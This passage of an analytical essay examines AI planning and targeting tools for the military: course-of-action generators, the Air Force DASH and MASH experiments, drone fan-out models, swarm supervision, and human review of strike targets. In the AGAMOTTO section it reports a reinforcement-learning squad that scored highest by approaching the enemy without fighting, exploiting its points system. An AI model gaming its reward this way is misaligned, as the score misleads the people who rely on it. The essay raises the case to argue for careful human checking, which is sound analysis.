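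There is much less evidence about the work of judging targets. Someone still has to decide whether the men around the launcher are soldiers and whether the damage to nearby houses would be excessive. The officer's rate of 80 targets an hour may include some of that work, or other people may have done it beforehand. Manson has called on the military to disclose how long people take over each decision and how many sources they use to check a target. Those two figures would be more useful than any further count of staff.

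The 2003 cell's record hints at what human judgment contributes. Artificial Bureaucracy cites a study by Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe, who found that American shift leaders pressed ahead while British ones, under stricter rules of engagement, stopped to reconsider the risks before approving a strike. The British-led shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and caused no significant collateral damage. They may also have had easier targets, so the difference proves little by itself. But those shifts would look less efficient in a comparison that counted only people and speed.

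## What planning software does and what remains to be checked

The reviewer of a target package judges a single building or launcher, whereas a plan has many parts that depend on one another. If a tanker aircraft will be twenty minutes late, the schedules for the bombers, their escorts and the jamming aircraft are all wrong. Software can now draft such plans in seconds, but somebody still has to check whether they would work.

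### From an order to a ranked list

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes how software could carry out the whole planning sequence. Nobody has tested the design as a complete system, but it follows the steps that staffs already use.

First, a language model reads the order from higher headquarters. Such orders have a fixed layout, so the model can pick out the assigned tasks and the commander's intent, a short statement of what the operation must achieve. It also has to infer unstated tasks. For instance, an order to take a hill may imply securing the road to it.

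Other software maps rivers, roads, ridges and weather, along with observed enemy units. It also estimates where unseen units are. If enemy doctrine puts artillery behind ridges and command posts on high ground, the software marks likely positions there. Observed units appear in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines.

In the paper's example, a battalion has to take a hill and a road from roughly three enemy companies. The software next combines the usable routes with the available troops and weapons into several candidate plans. It simulates a battle between each plan and the enemy's most likely plan, then scores each candidate on its chance of success, expected losses and reliability. The commander receives a ranking, with an explanation of where each plan gains or loses its advantage.

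Mistakes made early in planning carry through to the end. Park and colleagues consider mission analysis the step that needs the most precision, and warn that a wrong forecast of the enemy's plan can lead to manoeuvres that fail. The scores will not reveal such a mistake, because the simulation starts from the same wrong forecast. A reviewer therefore has to question the forecast, shown as dashed lines on the map, as well as the ranking.

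Park and colleagues also believe that current AI can generate every possible option once it has data on the routes, the enemy and the friendly forces. An experiment on a far smaller problem suggests this is too optimistic.

### Ten soldiers in a simulated village

*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army Cyber Institute prototype meant for leaders of small units, who have little help with planning beyond their own soldiers. The leader draws a route on the Tactical Assault Kit, a map application that US forces already use widely, and a simulator acts out the plan on a digital copy of the terrain. This part works for simple missions. A leader can use it to estimate how long the march will take and at what range the shooting may start.

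Getting the software to invent the plan was harder. Corbett used reinforcement learning, in which a program begins with random moves and learns which ones earn the most points. In the simulation, a squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad of similar size in Razish, a mock village at an Army training centre in California. The simulation ran at 50 times normal speed on a computer costing $4,000 to $5,000, the sort of machine a unit might have in the field. Corbett allowed six hours, roughly the time a small unit has for planning.

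Corbett tried five versions of the training. They took between 2.6 and 3.8 hours, well within the limit, but none produced a squad that could do the job. Four of the squads killed no enemies, and the fifth averaged one kill per run.

The version with the highest average score was one of the four that killed nobody. The points system may explain this. The program earned 0.002 points for each step that brought it closer to the enemy, 0.45 for each enemy soldier killed and another 5 for destroying the enemy squad. A run could last 5,000 steps, so a squad that only approached could have collected up to 10 points, slightly more than the 9.5 for killing ten soldiers and destroying their squad. Corbett's more general explanation is that the training settled too early on mediocre paths and never found the best ones. Under either explanation, a good score was not evidence of a good plan, so someone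 had to look at what the squad did.

The simulator also has gaps. Its soldiers cannot send scouts ahead, call for mortar fire or take cover inside buildings, which is a serious omission in a village. Corbett concludes that this kind of learning is probably insufficient by itself and suggests having the software improve the leader's own plan. That approach is untested, but it could make review easier because leaders would already know most of the plan they were checking. A study of how much time and mental effort the tool saves is still to come.

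### The Air Force's planning sprints

Software does better when planning mostly means choosing and combining items from known lists. The US Air Force tested this in 2025 in three Las Vegas experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams quickly built planning tools, and the Air Force compared the results with those of crews working by hand.

The public record consists mainly of press releases and interviews with the officers in charge. After the first experiment, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) quoted the project's leader as saying that machine support could dramatically cut decision time. The Air Force put the gain at sevenfold, with no more mistakes than people made (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025).

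The task in DASH-2 was to match weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude said that staff using traditional methods produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. That is about 400 times as fast per plan. But some of the software's plans would not have worked because of errors Claude described as subtle, such as not choosing the right sensor for the weather. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, rates the software's accuracy as on par with people's, so the staff presumably made mistakes too.

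The 400-fold figure leaves out the time needed to find those errors. If the staff checks all ten plans, the average check must take less than about 95 seconds for it to finish sooner than it would have by hand, which is little time to find a subtle mistake. If it checks only three, it can spend more than five minutes on each and still finish sooner.

In September 2025, DASH-3 moved on to full courses of action, including the refuelling, surveillance and jamming that support an attack. American, Canadian and British personnel took part. People needed about 19 minutes to plan, and 48% of their plans were viable, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable.

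Those impressive numbers came from conditions that favoured the software in several ways. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, explained them in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and gave them an hour. Most participants knew air operations best, and one was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also had to work with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data.

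Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing, from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missile statistics. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company behind the winning tool had standardised all the data beforehand, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form the tool could use. A headquarters in a war would have to do that work itself, repeatedly, as the information changed.

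The 97% figure is also the score of the best competing tool, and the Air Force has not published the other scores. Ohlund said that none of the six company tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. The organisers had to add the weather by hand.

Some of these caveats matter less than they seem to, because real staffs also face unfamiliar problems, too much reading and too little time. Software that retains every page would be useful to them. A staff working on familiar problems with its own data would probably do better than 48%, but no published test shows how much better.

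People under pressure produced a viable plan only 48% of the time, so they may also struggle to recognise a bad one from the software. Checking a plan can be easier than inventing one, but the published results don't cover how well participants checked the software's plans. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the tools' output as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. A viable plan can still need work, which adds to the one minute the software takes.

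### From one task an hour to five or six

The Air Force linked the functions in May 2026, in a two-week experiment called MASH. One tool recommended what could be done about a target, the next ranked the means of doing it, and the last added the supporting forces. Tools from different companies exchanged data through software from the Air Force Research Laboratory.

In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said the captain's team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier. With the tool, the team completed five or six in that time, or one every 8 to 12 minutes.

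This gain is far smaller than 400-fold, but it is probably closer to what a staff would notice because it covers a team's work with the tool, not just the computing. If the software's share took almost no time, Amdahl's law implies that people still did 17% to 20% of the original work. How much of that was checking is unknown. The estimate comes from one officer in a press release, and a week's practice may account for part of the improvement.

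In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that analysis of the MASH data was continuing and that early trends showed much faster decisions. On 8 September, the U.S. Space Force (2026) announced the results of another two-week DASH experiment. In ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, Elizabeth Frost, who led the experiment for the research laboratory, said that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's mental resources. Frost cited workload data, which the laboratory's human performance specialists have collected since at least DASH-2. But the public accounts include no workload figures and no measurement of how long people took to check a plan. These two results would best show whether the tools reduce a staff's workload or only shift it to other tasks.

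MASH also showed how better plans can require more approvals. The software considers options that combine aircraft with cyber attacks and effects on satellites. Ohlund pointed out that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber effect and can only prepare the option for the right commander. A plan that combines all three may therefore need approval from three commanders, while a simple air strike might have needed only one.

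### Which checks a program can do

Two of the companies in DASH-2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need five hours to read the solutions to a single problem. Many of them probably differ only in small ways, and a commander needs just one that works. But with that many solutions, a program has to reduce the 300 to a handful.

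If 97% of plans are viable and errors occur independently, about one in four batches of ten contains at least one plan that would fail. A staff can reduce its work by checking only the plan the commander prefers, but it then loses some of the benefit of the other nine, because the commander compared the plans using scores that nobody had verified.

A program can do much of the checking when a question has a definite answer and the answer is in the data. It can add up the fuel for a flight, compare a target's coordinates with the no-strike list and detect that two missions need the same tanker at the same time. It can do this for all 300 solutions in moments, without the lapses that boredom causes in people. Giving this work to software is therefore one of the more promising ways to reduce reviewers' workload.

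The software often lacks the data it needs for such checks. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a target that requires four long-range cruise missiles. The software finds a squadron with two available pilots and two F-35s that can carry two missiles each, so the plan appears to work. But firing this missile requires a special qualification. If the pilots' records are only in the squadron's own files, somebody has to contact the squadron and ask. Similar last-minute questions come up about whether extra fuel tanks are available or how many of a ship's launch tubes are working. Software that treats a missing record as a pass will approve some plans that cannot be carried out.

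Old data can be worse than missing data. Staffs now often keep separate copies of the target list and the no-strike list at different headquarters. If a building moves from the target list to the no-strike list and one copy is out of date, a program using that copy could check the plan without error and still allow the strike.

Software can also check for mistakes that people have already found. In DASH-2, a single change to one tool's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Once someone notices that a plan used the wrong sensor for cloudy weather, a programmer can write a rule to catch that error, and reviewers no longer have to look for it. Reviewers then have to find the errors that nobody has thought of, which are rarer and harder to spot.

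Other parts of a plan depend on judgement. For the commander who must keep the port open, a program might recommend seizing the hills by the route with the fewest casualties, even if this fills the only road from the docks with military traffic for two days. The plan would satisfy every rule about fuel and timing but fail to keep the port open. The software would detect this only if someone had specified that the road mattered.

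| Question about the plan | What a program can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Can the aircraft reach the target? | Distance, fuel and tanker times | Whether the reserve is large enough if something goes wrong |
| Can the crew use the weapon? | Qualification records, if they are current | Whether this crew should fly a third mission in two days |
| May the force strike this place? | Coordinates against the latest no-strike list | Whether the use of the building has changed, and whether civilian harm would be excessive |
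| Does the plan fulfil the mission? | Whether every assigned task appears in it | Whether the result is what the commander wants |
| Will it survive the enemy's response? | Results against a set of simulated responses | What else the enemy might do |
| Is the risk acceptable? | Estimated losses | Whether the objective is worth them |

The rows in the table sometimes overlap. A program can correctly multiply a missile's estimated chance of hitting its target, but a specialist must judge whether that estimate holds for tonight's weather and this enemy's jammers. Simulation can also help with judgement. Testing a plan against fifty enemy responses may reveal a weakness that the staff missed, although it cannot show that the enemy has no other response.

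### A faster air tasking cycle

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco apply these ideas to the 72-hour air tasking cycle. They expect software to speed up the stages from target development to writing the order, which add up to 60 hours of work. These gains are projections, because the system they describe does not exist.

During target development, planning software would give staffs one shared database in place of the spreadsheets and slides they struggle to keep consistent. For weapon selection, it would gather the facts about aircraft, crews and fuel, but experienced planners would still choose the weapons and work out the tactics. The software would write the air tasking order, including call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling times, almost automatically, and people would then review and approve it.

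Allocation, which assigns the available aircraft to missions and puts them in sequence, offers the clearest time saving. It now takes 12 to 18 hours, an estimate the study derives from a 2005 dissertation by three Air Force officers. An algorithm could produce a schedule in minutes, much as parcel companies' software does for deliveries. The study estimates that the stage would take a few hours including review and revision. If that means three hours and nothing else changes, the full cycle would fall from 72 hours to between 57 and 63.

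A more ambitious case, with illustrative numbers that do not come from the study, shows how much the length of the cycle depends on review. If the stages did not overlap and all 60 hours of work ran ten times faster, the work would take 6 hours and the whole cycle 18, including the 12 hours for guidance. If 12 of the 60 hours were review that nobody could shorten, the other 48 would shrink to about 5, and the cycle would take about 29 hours.

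Even this is generous, because some of the stages overlap in practice, so the 60 hours of work take 48 hours on the clock. The other 24 hours of the three-day cycle are 12 for guidance and 12 between the release of the order and the first missions. If only the 48 hours run ten times faster, the cycle takes 29 hours, with no time for review. If 12 of the 48 are set aside for review and not sped up, it takes about 40. That would still be much shorter than three days, but too long for the staff to promise a morning strike on a target chosen the evening before.

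The headquarters could lose some of the time saved because of how it makes decisions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that faster processes rarely improve operations much unless decision roles and responsibilities for validation also change. For example, if a commander approves the schedule at a fixed meeting every evening, a draft ready by noon waits until then. The staff could use those hours to examine the plan more closely or to look at alternatives, which the study counts as a legitimate use of the time.

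The software may help most with late changes. The target list locks 36 hours before the missions begin, because a new target can upset the whole schedule. The aircraft for it have to come from another mission, which may then lack an escort, and moving an escort may leave a tanker in the wrong place. People can rarely work through these effects in time. Software could trace them quickly and offer several ways to fit the new target in. Crews and planners would have to check every changed mission, so a schedule that changes four missions may be better than a slightly more efficient one that changes forty.

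## How many units or machines one person can direct

A headquarters that plans faster could send orders to more brigades, ships or drones, but units still need attention after the orders go out. They get stuck, run short of fuel and ask for permission to do things the plan did not cover. The number of units one person can direct depends on how often each needs a decision and how long each decision takes.

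### Three to six subordinates

General Sir Ian Hamilton, who commanded the Allied landings at Gallipoli, wrote in 1921 that one person can effectively direct three to six others. He preferred three near the top of an army and six near the bottom, because subordinates with smaller responsibilities take up less of a superior's time. This was a rule of thumb based on his long career, not on measurements.

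In 1933 the management consultant V. A. Graicunas gave an argument for a limit of about that size: each new subordinate adds many more than one relationship. Suppose the port commander has two brigades. The commander can talk to each brigade commander alone, which makes two relationships. Graicunas counted two more for talking to either of them while the other is present. The brigade commanders also deal with each other, and this counts once in each direction, so there are six in all. For n subordinates the total is

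n(2^(n−1) + n − 1)

| Subordinates | Commander with one person | Commander with one person, others present | Between subordinates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 18 |
| 4 | 4 | 28 | 12 | 44 |
| 5 | 5 | 75 | 20 | 100 |
| 6 | 6 | 186 | 30 | 222 |

A sixth brigade increases the force by a fifth but more than doubles the number of relationships. Nearly all of that increase comes from the third column, which is the weakest part of the argument. It includes every possible grouping of subordinates, whether or not they ever meet, and gives each the same weight as a daily conversation with a brigade commander. Without that column, the total is n², which rises from 25 for five brigades to 36 for six. If the brigades fought in separate valleys and never affected each other, only the commander's one-to-one relationships, in the second column, would remain.

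The formula also doesn't include a limit on how many relationships a person can manage, so it cannot by itself show that six subordinates are acceptable and seven are too many. Its remaining valid point is that units are harder to direct when they get in each other's way. For example, two brigades that share a road need more of the commander's time than two brigades with separate roads.

Armies raise this limit by delegating. The port commander can tell a brigade commander to hold the hills and let that officer decide where each company goes. Suppose a brigade that must ask about every move takes ten minutes of the commander's time per hour. Six such brigades would fill the hour. If a brigade asks only when it wants to leave its area, it might take two minutes, and the commander could in theory direct thirty. Thirty would be too many in practice, because a commander with no spare time keeps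 everyone waiting, like any reviewer whose queue is close to capacity. But the commander might manage eight brigades this way, when even six were too many without delegation.

Delegation works because the subordinate takes on part of the responsibility as well as the work. A brigade commander must judge whether an attack is lawful, must refuse a plainly criminal order, and can face a court for getting it wrong. The superior is still answerable but doesn't have to repeat every judgement. Software can take over work, such as choosing a drone's route, but not the duties that the law of war assigns to people. A decision that a captain could have made on the spot therefore goes back to whoever is in charge of the drone.

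AI may also make headquarters smaller. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS argues that staffs still follow a pattern from Napoleon's time, and that armies could rebuild them with fewer people around AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control programme is meant to replace staff sections' separate systems with shared data, which could also save labour.

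A staff of 50 that does the work of 100 is cheaper and harder for the enemy to find, but its commander may still be able to direct only the same five brigades. For the commander to direct a sixth, the software would have to reduce the number of decisions that reach the commander. Coordination between brigades looks like the most promising place to start. If two brigades plan to cross the same bridge at the same time, a program can detect the conflict and propose an order of crossing without involving the commander.

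### The same question for robots

Robotics researchers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many robots one operator can supervise. The estimate depends on how long each robot can be left alone and how long it needs attention. Olsen and Wood proposed the measure in *Fan-out* in 2004 for search and rescue, and others soon applied it to military drones.

The usual version is easy to derive. A drone works alone for a while, the neglect time (NT), and then needs the operator for a while, the interaction time (IT). One full cycle lasts NT + IT, and the operator is busy with that drone for only IT of it. The operator can spend the rest of the cycle on other drones, so the number that fits is

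fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

If each drone can be left alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, one operator can direct 10 drones, a fan-out of 10. The operator spends one minute on each and returns to the first just as it needs attention again.

The "+ 1" counts the drone the operator is dealing with, assuming it keeps doing useful work in the meantime. If it has to hover idly during its minute of attention, the answer for the example is 9 instead of 10. Olsen and Wood allowed for such cases. They pointed out that a car is nearly always moving while somebody steers it but can hardly be left alone, so one person can drive one car. A factory robot does nothing during a day of setup and then runs for months, so one person can look after a great many.

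Neglect time was hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first gave simulated robots random goals and timed how long each ran before it arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than those they saw when people were in charge. Users turned a robot round early when they saw a dead end coming, or gave it short, safe goals because they didn't trust it with long ones. A more capable robot therefore raises fan-out only to the extent that its operator trusts it.

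Interaction time also includes more than giving an order. Olsen and Wood divided it into choosing which robot to help, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and entering the command. In their experience, entering the command was a minor part when there were several robots. Choosing and recalling probably take longer as the number of robots grows, so the interaction time for ten drones may be well over the one minute measured with two or three.

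### What waiting does to the number

The simple formula assumes that the operator turns to each drone at the moment it needs help. Two things prevent this. The operator may be busy with another drone, or may not have noticed that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added both delays to the formula as a waiting time (WT):

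fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each drone runs alone for 9 minutes, needs 1 minute of attention and waits 2 minutes for it, one person can direct 9/3 + 1, or 4, drones. With no waiting, the number would be 10. It falls fastest in the first seconds of waiting, and a wait of half a minute already reduces it to 7.

With four drones on a twelve-minute cycle, the operator works for only four minutes out of twelve. The formula counts a minute in which a drone waits as a minute of the operator's work, so it doesn't measure when the operator is fully occupied. Counting waiting time this way makes sense for an aircraft circling within range of a missile battery, but less sense for a ground robot parked behind a wall. Cummings and Mitchell treat the result as an upper limit, not as a forecast of what a given person will manage.

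Several studies they cite found that operators perform significantly worse when busy more than 70% of the time. For the drones that need one minute of attention in every ten, this would limit one operator to seven, even if none ever had to wait.

To measure the waiting times, Cummings and Mitchell tested 12 people on a simulator. Nine were officers or in officer training, and nine had some piloting experience, but none had flown military drones in operations. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person supervised four simulated aircraft that were attacking air defences. The aircraft flew planned routes by themselves. The operator had to change the plan when threats or targets moved, and in most versions also had to order each aircraft to arm and fire. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13.

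Three people worked with each of four versions of the software. The simplest showed the schedule as a text table, and another showed it as a timeline. A third, more automated version also marked periods when several aircraft would need the operator at once and suggested how to spread out the work. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

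Including the measured waiting times in the formula cut the predicted capacity for the busier session by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. Most of the delay occurred because operators did not realise that an aircraft needed them, and only a small part came from queues. These lapses accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. The total includes the time an aircraft waited while the operator solved its problem. Operators forgot to fire and left an aircraft circling over its target, or let one fly into a threat area without trying to turn it away.

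The version with suggestions did surprisingly badly. Its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the aircraft. Following a suggestion removed one busy period but sometimes created another, which led to a new suggestion. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that in the busier session these operators were not effectively controlling even the four aircraft they had. Apparently, a planning tool meant to save operators' attention can take up that attention if it keeps suggesting improvements.

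Capacity fell by 36% even with the version of the program that fired unless the operator vetoed the shot. The program armed and fired the weapons, but it could not detect when a new threat had made a route dangerous, and operators sometimes missed this too. They also remained responsible for deciding whether each shot was appropriate. Replacing approval with a veto saved operators some clicks, but most of the need to pay attention remained.

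Three people per version is a very small sample, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from it. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time to fit a strike of several hours into 30 minutes, so events came more quickly than they would in an actual mission. Every participant controlled four aircraft throughout, so the experiment did not directly test the drop of 36% to 67%, which is a change in what the formula predicts. In earlier simulations that Cummings and Mitchell list, people controlled from 1 to 12 aircraft, depending on how much the aircraft did for themselves.

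### One commander and a hundred robots

Thirteen years later a single person directed a far larger number outdoors. OFFSET, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, tested swarms of small drones and ground robots in mock towns on US Army bases. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied one team's commanders in the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

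The commander could not see the robots and instead wore a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the town. On 16 November, with important visitors watching, the plan was to launch every working vehicle at once and keep as many as possible moving. The commander deployed 74 different drones and ground robots in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles, and the number deployed reached 103.

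A program estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Across all the shifts, 377 of 12,181 estimates counted as overload, or about 3%. On the day visitors came, the share was 16% while they were watching and about 5% afterwards. The longest unbroken stretch of overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds.

These results differ from those of the simulator experiment, in which some people lost track of four aircraft, mainly because OFFSET's commanders gave orders to groups. Commanders in the simulator had to deal with each aircraft and, in most versions, each shot. OFFSET's two commanders were also experts who had helped to develop the system since 2017 and practised with it for several hours a week.

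Before a shift, the team wrote a mission plan in phases. The commander started a phase with one action, which sent dozens of vehicles off on their tasks. The plan for 16 November opened with eight tasks. To add a task, the commander could point at a building in the model and order a survey of it, and a program picked suitable vehicles nearby. The vehicles found their own routes, and those with low batteries could swap places with fresh ones. Later in that shift, the commander issued one order intended for nearly sixty vehicles. Adams, quoted by Oregon State University, compared the job to that of a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments.

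Fan-out can describe control of drone groups if the formula counts groups instead of individual drones. Suppose a group of twenty drones can be left alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention. One operator can handle ten such groups, or 200 drones. The limit depends on how many things need separate attention, and each group counts as one. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), an earlier survey, found that an operator's workload can stay constant as a swarm grows if the controls apply to the whole swarm, and that manual control produced the highest workload.

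The commander's workload at Fort Campbell rose when groups of vehicles broke up. Launching so many vehicles at once left some blocked by others, and the commander had to nudge them free or send them elsewhere. The day's highest workload estimate came while the commander was trying to find out which drones were still stuck and whether those flying home had finished their tasks or been knocked out of the exercise. Naming particular vehicles for a task also took more work than letting the program choose. When a swarm runs into trouble, its commander thus has to manage vehicles individually for a while.

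Several problems make the 3% figure less certain. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from a model of a different task. The noise meter kept failing, and they filled the gaps with random values drawn around the average. Stress probably made some estimates too high, since it raises heart rate even when a person is hardly moving. The commanders' own workload ratings on the day of the visit were mostly lower than the program's estimates for the time the visitors were there.

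Saying that "one person" directed a swarm also leaves out the many people who supported it. They changed the batteries, which lasted 10 to 20 minutes, watched for accidents, ran the program that assigned vehicles, and walked through the launch area to revive drones that the exercise had put out of action. Both commanders worked together to direct the largest swarm of the exercise, which had 140 real vehicles and 60 simulated ones. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another team in the same programme divided the human work into five roles. Its "swarm commander" planned the mission and coordinated the team but did not command the swarm directly. The swarm operator and the swarm health engineer had separate jobs.

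The exercise also removed the problem of recognising targets. Printed tags, similar to large bar codes, stood in for enemies, bombs and civilians. When a drone read a tag, software looked up the number to identify what the tag represented, so no commander had to decide from a blurred picture whether a group of men were fighters. OFFSET showed that one trained person can send a hundred robots round a town to collect information, but it did not test whether that person could judge what they found.

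### Newer models and larger fleets

Part of the disagreement may come from the formulas. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, argues that older fan-out models are too optimistic because "neglect time" combines how long a robot can manage alone with how long the human actually leaves it alone. Olsen and Wood had run into this difference when their users kept steering robots away from dead ends. Perkins measures the two separately. The robot's ability sets the potential fan-out, and the actual fan-out depends on how well the operator's attention matches that ability. An operator who checks a drone every two minutes when it could run for nine gets little benefit from the other seven. In three experiments, this model predicted the measured fan-out much better than the older ones did.

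Perkins also extended the model to group commands, which are necessary for directing large numbers of robots, and found that the operator sees less of each robot and has less control over it. That may be a good tradeoff when surveying a town, but it's a worse one if a single drone in the group has found something that a person needs to look at closely.

A change in the number of drones can make a swarm harder even to watch. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people recruited online watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the effort this took. When the swarm had just shrunk slightly, people tended to rate the effort as equal to or higher than for a swarm that had stayed at that size. When it had just grown slightly, they rated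 the effort as equal or lower. Larger changes did not have this effect on the ratings, but a large increase made people less accurate.

If this carries over to real operations, an operator who loses drones one by one won't feel the relief expected from having fewer drones. However, the task was very simple, and nobody had to give orders or approve anything. Hunt and colleagues expect that in practice software will do most of the watching, while people assign tasks and deal with new problems.

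Armed forces are already assigning several machines to one operator, though research has not settled how many one person can direct. Ukraine is short of soldiers, so it is building more autonomy into its drones and ground robots to make this possible. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reports that the Ukrainian drone unit Lasar's Group is putting a raid of five bombers under one pilot. That is far fewer than OFFSET's hundred, but these aircraft carry real bombs. If the unit chooses the targets before take-off, the pilot has to bring five aircraft to known places, but if the pilot has to find targets on the way, each bomber can require a separate decision.

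The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced a Pentagon competition in January with up to $100 million in awards. The Orchestrator software is meant to turn a commander's instructions, given by speech, text or touch, into orders for a whole fleet of different vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose group helped launch the competition, wanted people to command machines in plain language, without clicking through menus. He also said that the human, as "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why.

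On 19 November 2026 the department said it had advanced the programme, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). A Navy SEAL who works on the department's unmanned systems said the new tools would cut operators' workload and give commanders more options. The competition partly tests this. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators put each entry through live trials and consider whether it reduces the operator's workload and works with different kinds of vehicle. The department plans to publish the results when the competition ends.

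Giving orders in plain language probably won't help much if it only replaces the menus, because Olsen and Wood found that entering commands was a minor part of the work. It could help a great deal if one sentence can direct forty vehicles that used to need forty orders. Neither improvement makes Donovan's other condition easier to meet. The operator still has to understand what all forty vehicles are doing, and Perkins's results suggest that group commands tend to reduce that understanding.

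### Moving drones and approving strikes

Suppose the port commander has sixty drones to search the hills for rocket launchers. One operator can send them out with a single order, much as at Fort Campbell, and doubling the number of drones would add little to the operator's work.

Say each drone searches for an average of six hours before it finds something that looks like a launcher. It then has to keep watching the spot while a review team spends 20 minutes on the legal and civilian-harm check. The review team can leave each drone alone for 360 minutes and must attend to it for 20, so the fan-out is 360/20 + 1, or 19. If each find also waits an hour for review, the formula that includes waiting time gives 5.5. Sixty drones would produce nine or ten finds an hour, so the port would need four review teams to keep up, but still only one person to fly the drones. Doubling the number of drones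 would double the reviewers' work.

Group commands work for movement because drones are usually interchangeable. If the nearest has a flat battery, the software sends the next. Mistakes are also often easy to correct, since a blocked drone hovers until somebody intervenes. Launchers aren't interchangeable as targets. One may stand alone in a field and another beside a school, and a reviewer learns nothing about the second by checking the first. A strike on the wrong one also can't be undone. An order such as "attack every launcher you find" would be a single command, but someone would still have to judge each launcher separately.

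Sometimes one judgement can cover several targets. If ten launchers drive in convoy along an empty road, the same evidence identifies them all, the risk to civilians is the same, and a commander can reasonably approve one attack on the whole column. Additional Protocol I restricts this where civilians live close together, forbidding bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single one. A commander can send sixty drones over a town with one order, but ten launchers hidden in ten different streets are still ten targets, and the risk to nearby civilians has to be considered for each.

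## How well people check what the software proposes

The protection gained by checking every launcher separately depends on what the reviewer does in the time available. In 45 seconds, a reviewer can confirm that a target package contains coordinates, a label and a recommended weapon. The same 45 seconds might be enough to notice that the supposed launcher is a lorry carrying drainpipes. The record will show an approval even if the reviewer misses this.

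### What a real check involves

The reviewer starts with a screen, where Maven's map puts yellow boxes around potential targets and blue outlines around friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. Small display choices can matter a good deal. In Hendrix's interview, Manson recalled that the early developers had to choose between marking a person with a box, which leaves the picture visible, and a blob, which could hide whether the person has a weapon on one shoulder.

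Reviewers also need to know whether they are confirming what an object is or approving a strike on it. *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (OODA Loop, 2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which software searched satellite images, picked a decommissioned tank as a target, and prompted soldiers to confirm it. They did, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The label was correct, but a decommissioned tank was a sensible target only because this was an exercise. In a war, firing at a correctly labeled wreck would waste a rocket and might kill someone sheltering beside it.

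A complete form can also be wrong. Manson told Hendrix about a 2001 strike in Afghanistan that American troops called in with a device whose battery had run out. When the device came back on, it reset the coordinates to its own position, and the missile hit the Americans. A reviewer who only checked that the coordinates were filled in would have missed the mistake. To catch it, someone had to plot the point on a map and see who was there.

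The reviewer therefore needs evidence that does not come from the proposal. If software detects a launcher behind the fish cannery in a photograph, an intercepted call from the launcher's crew is independent support. A second program's reading of the same photograph adds much less, because a tarpaulin could fool both programs. In PBS's *AI Goes to War* (2026), Manson said that some US agencies now produce intelligence documents entirely with AI, and that no human ever looks at them. If one of these documents repeats a false detection, a reviewer who finds both on the map could mistake them for independent sources.

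Some checks, such as reading the date on a photograph, take seconds, but others take hours however fast the reviewer works. To find out whether families sleep in a cannery, somebody has to watch it overnight, which may take ten hours but only five minutes of the reviewer's attention. An officer who handles 80 targets an hour cannot answer questions like that unless someone has already collected the information.

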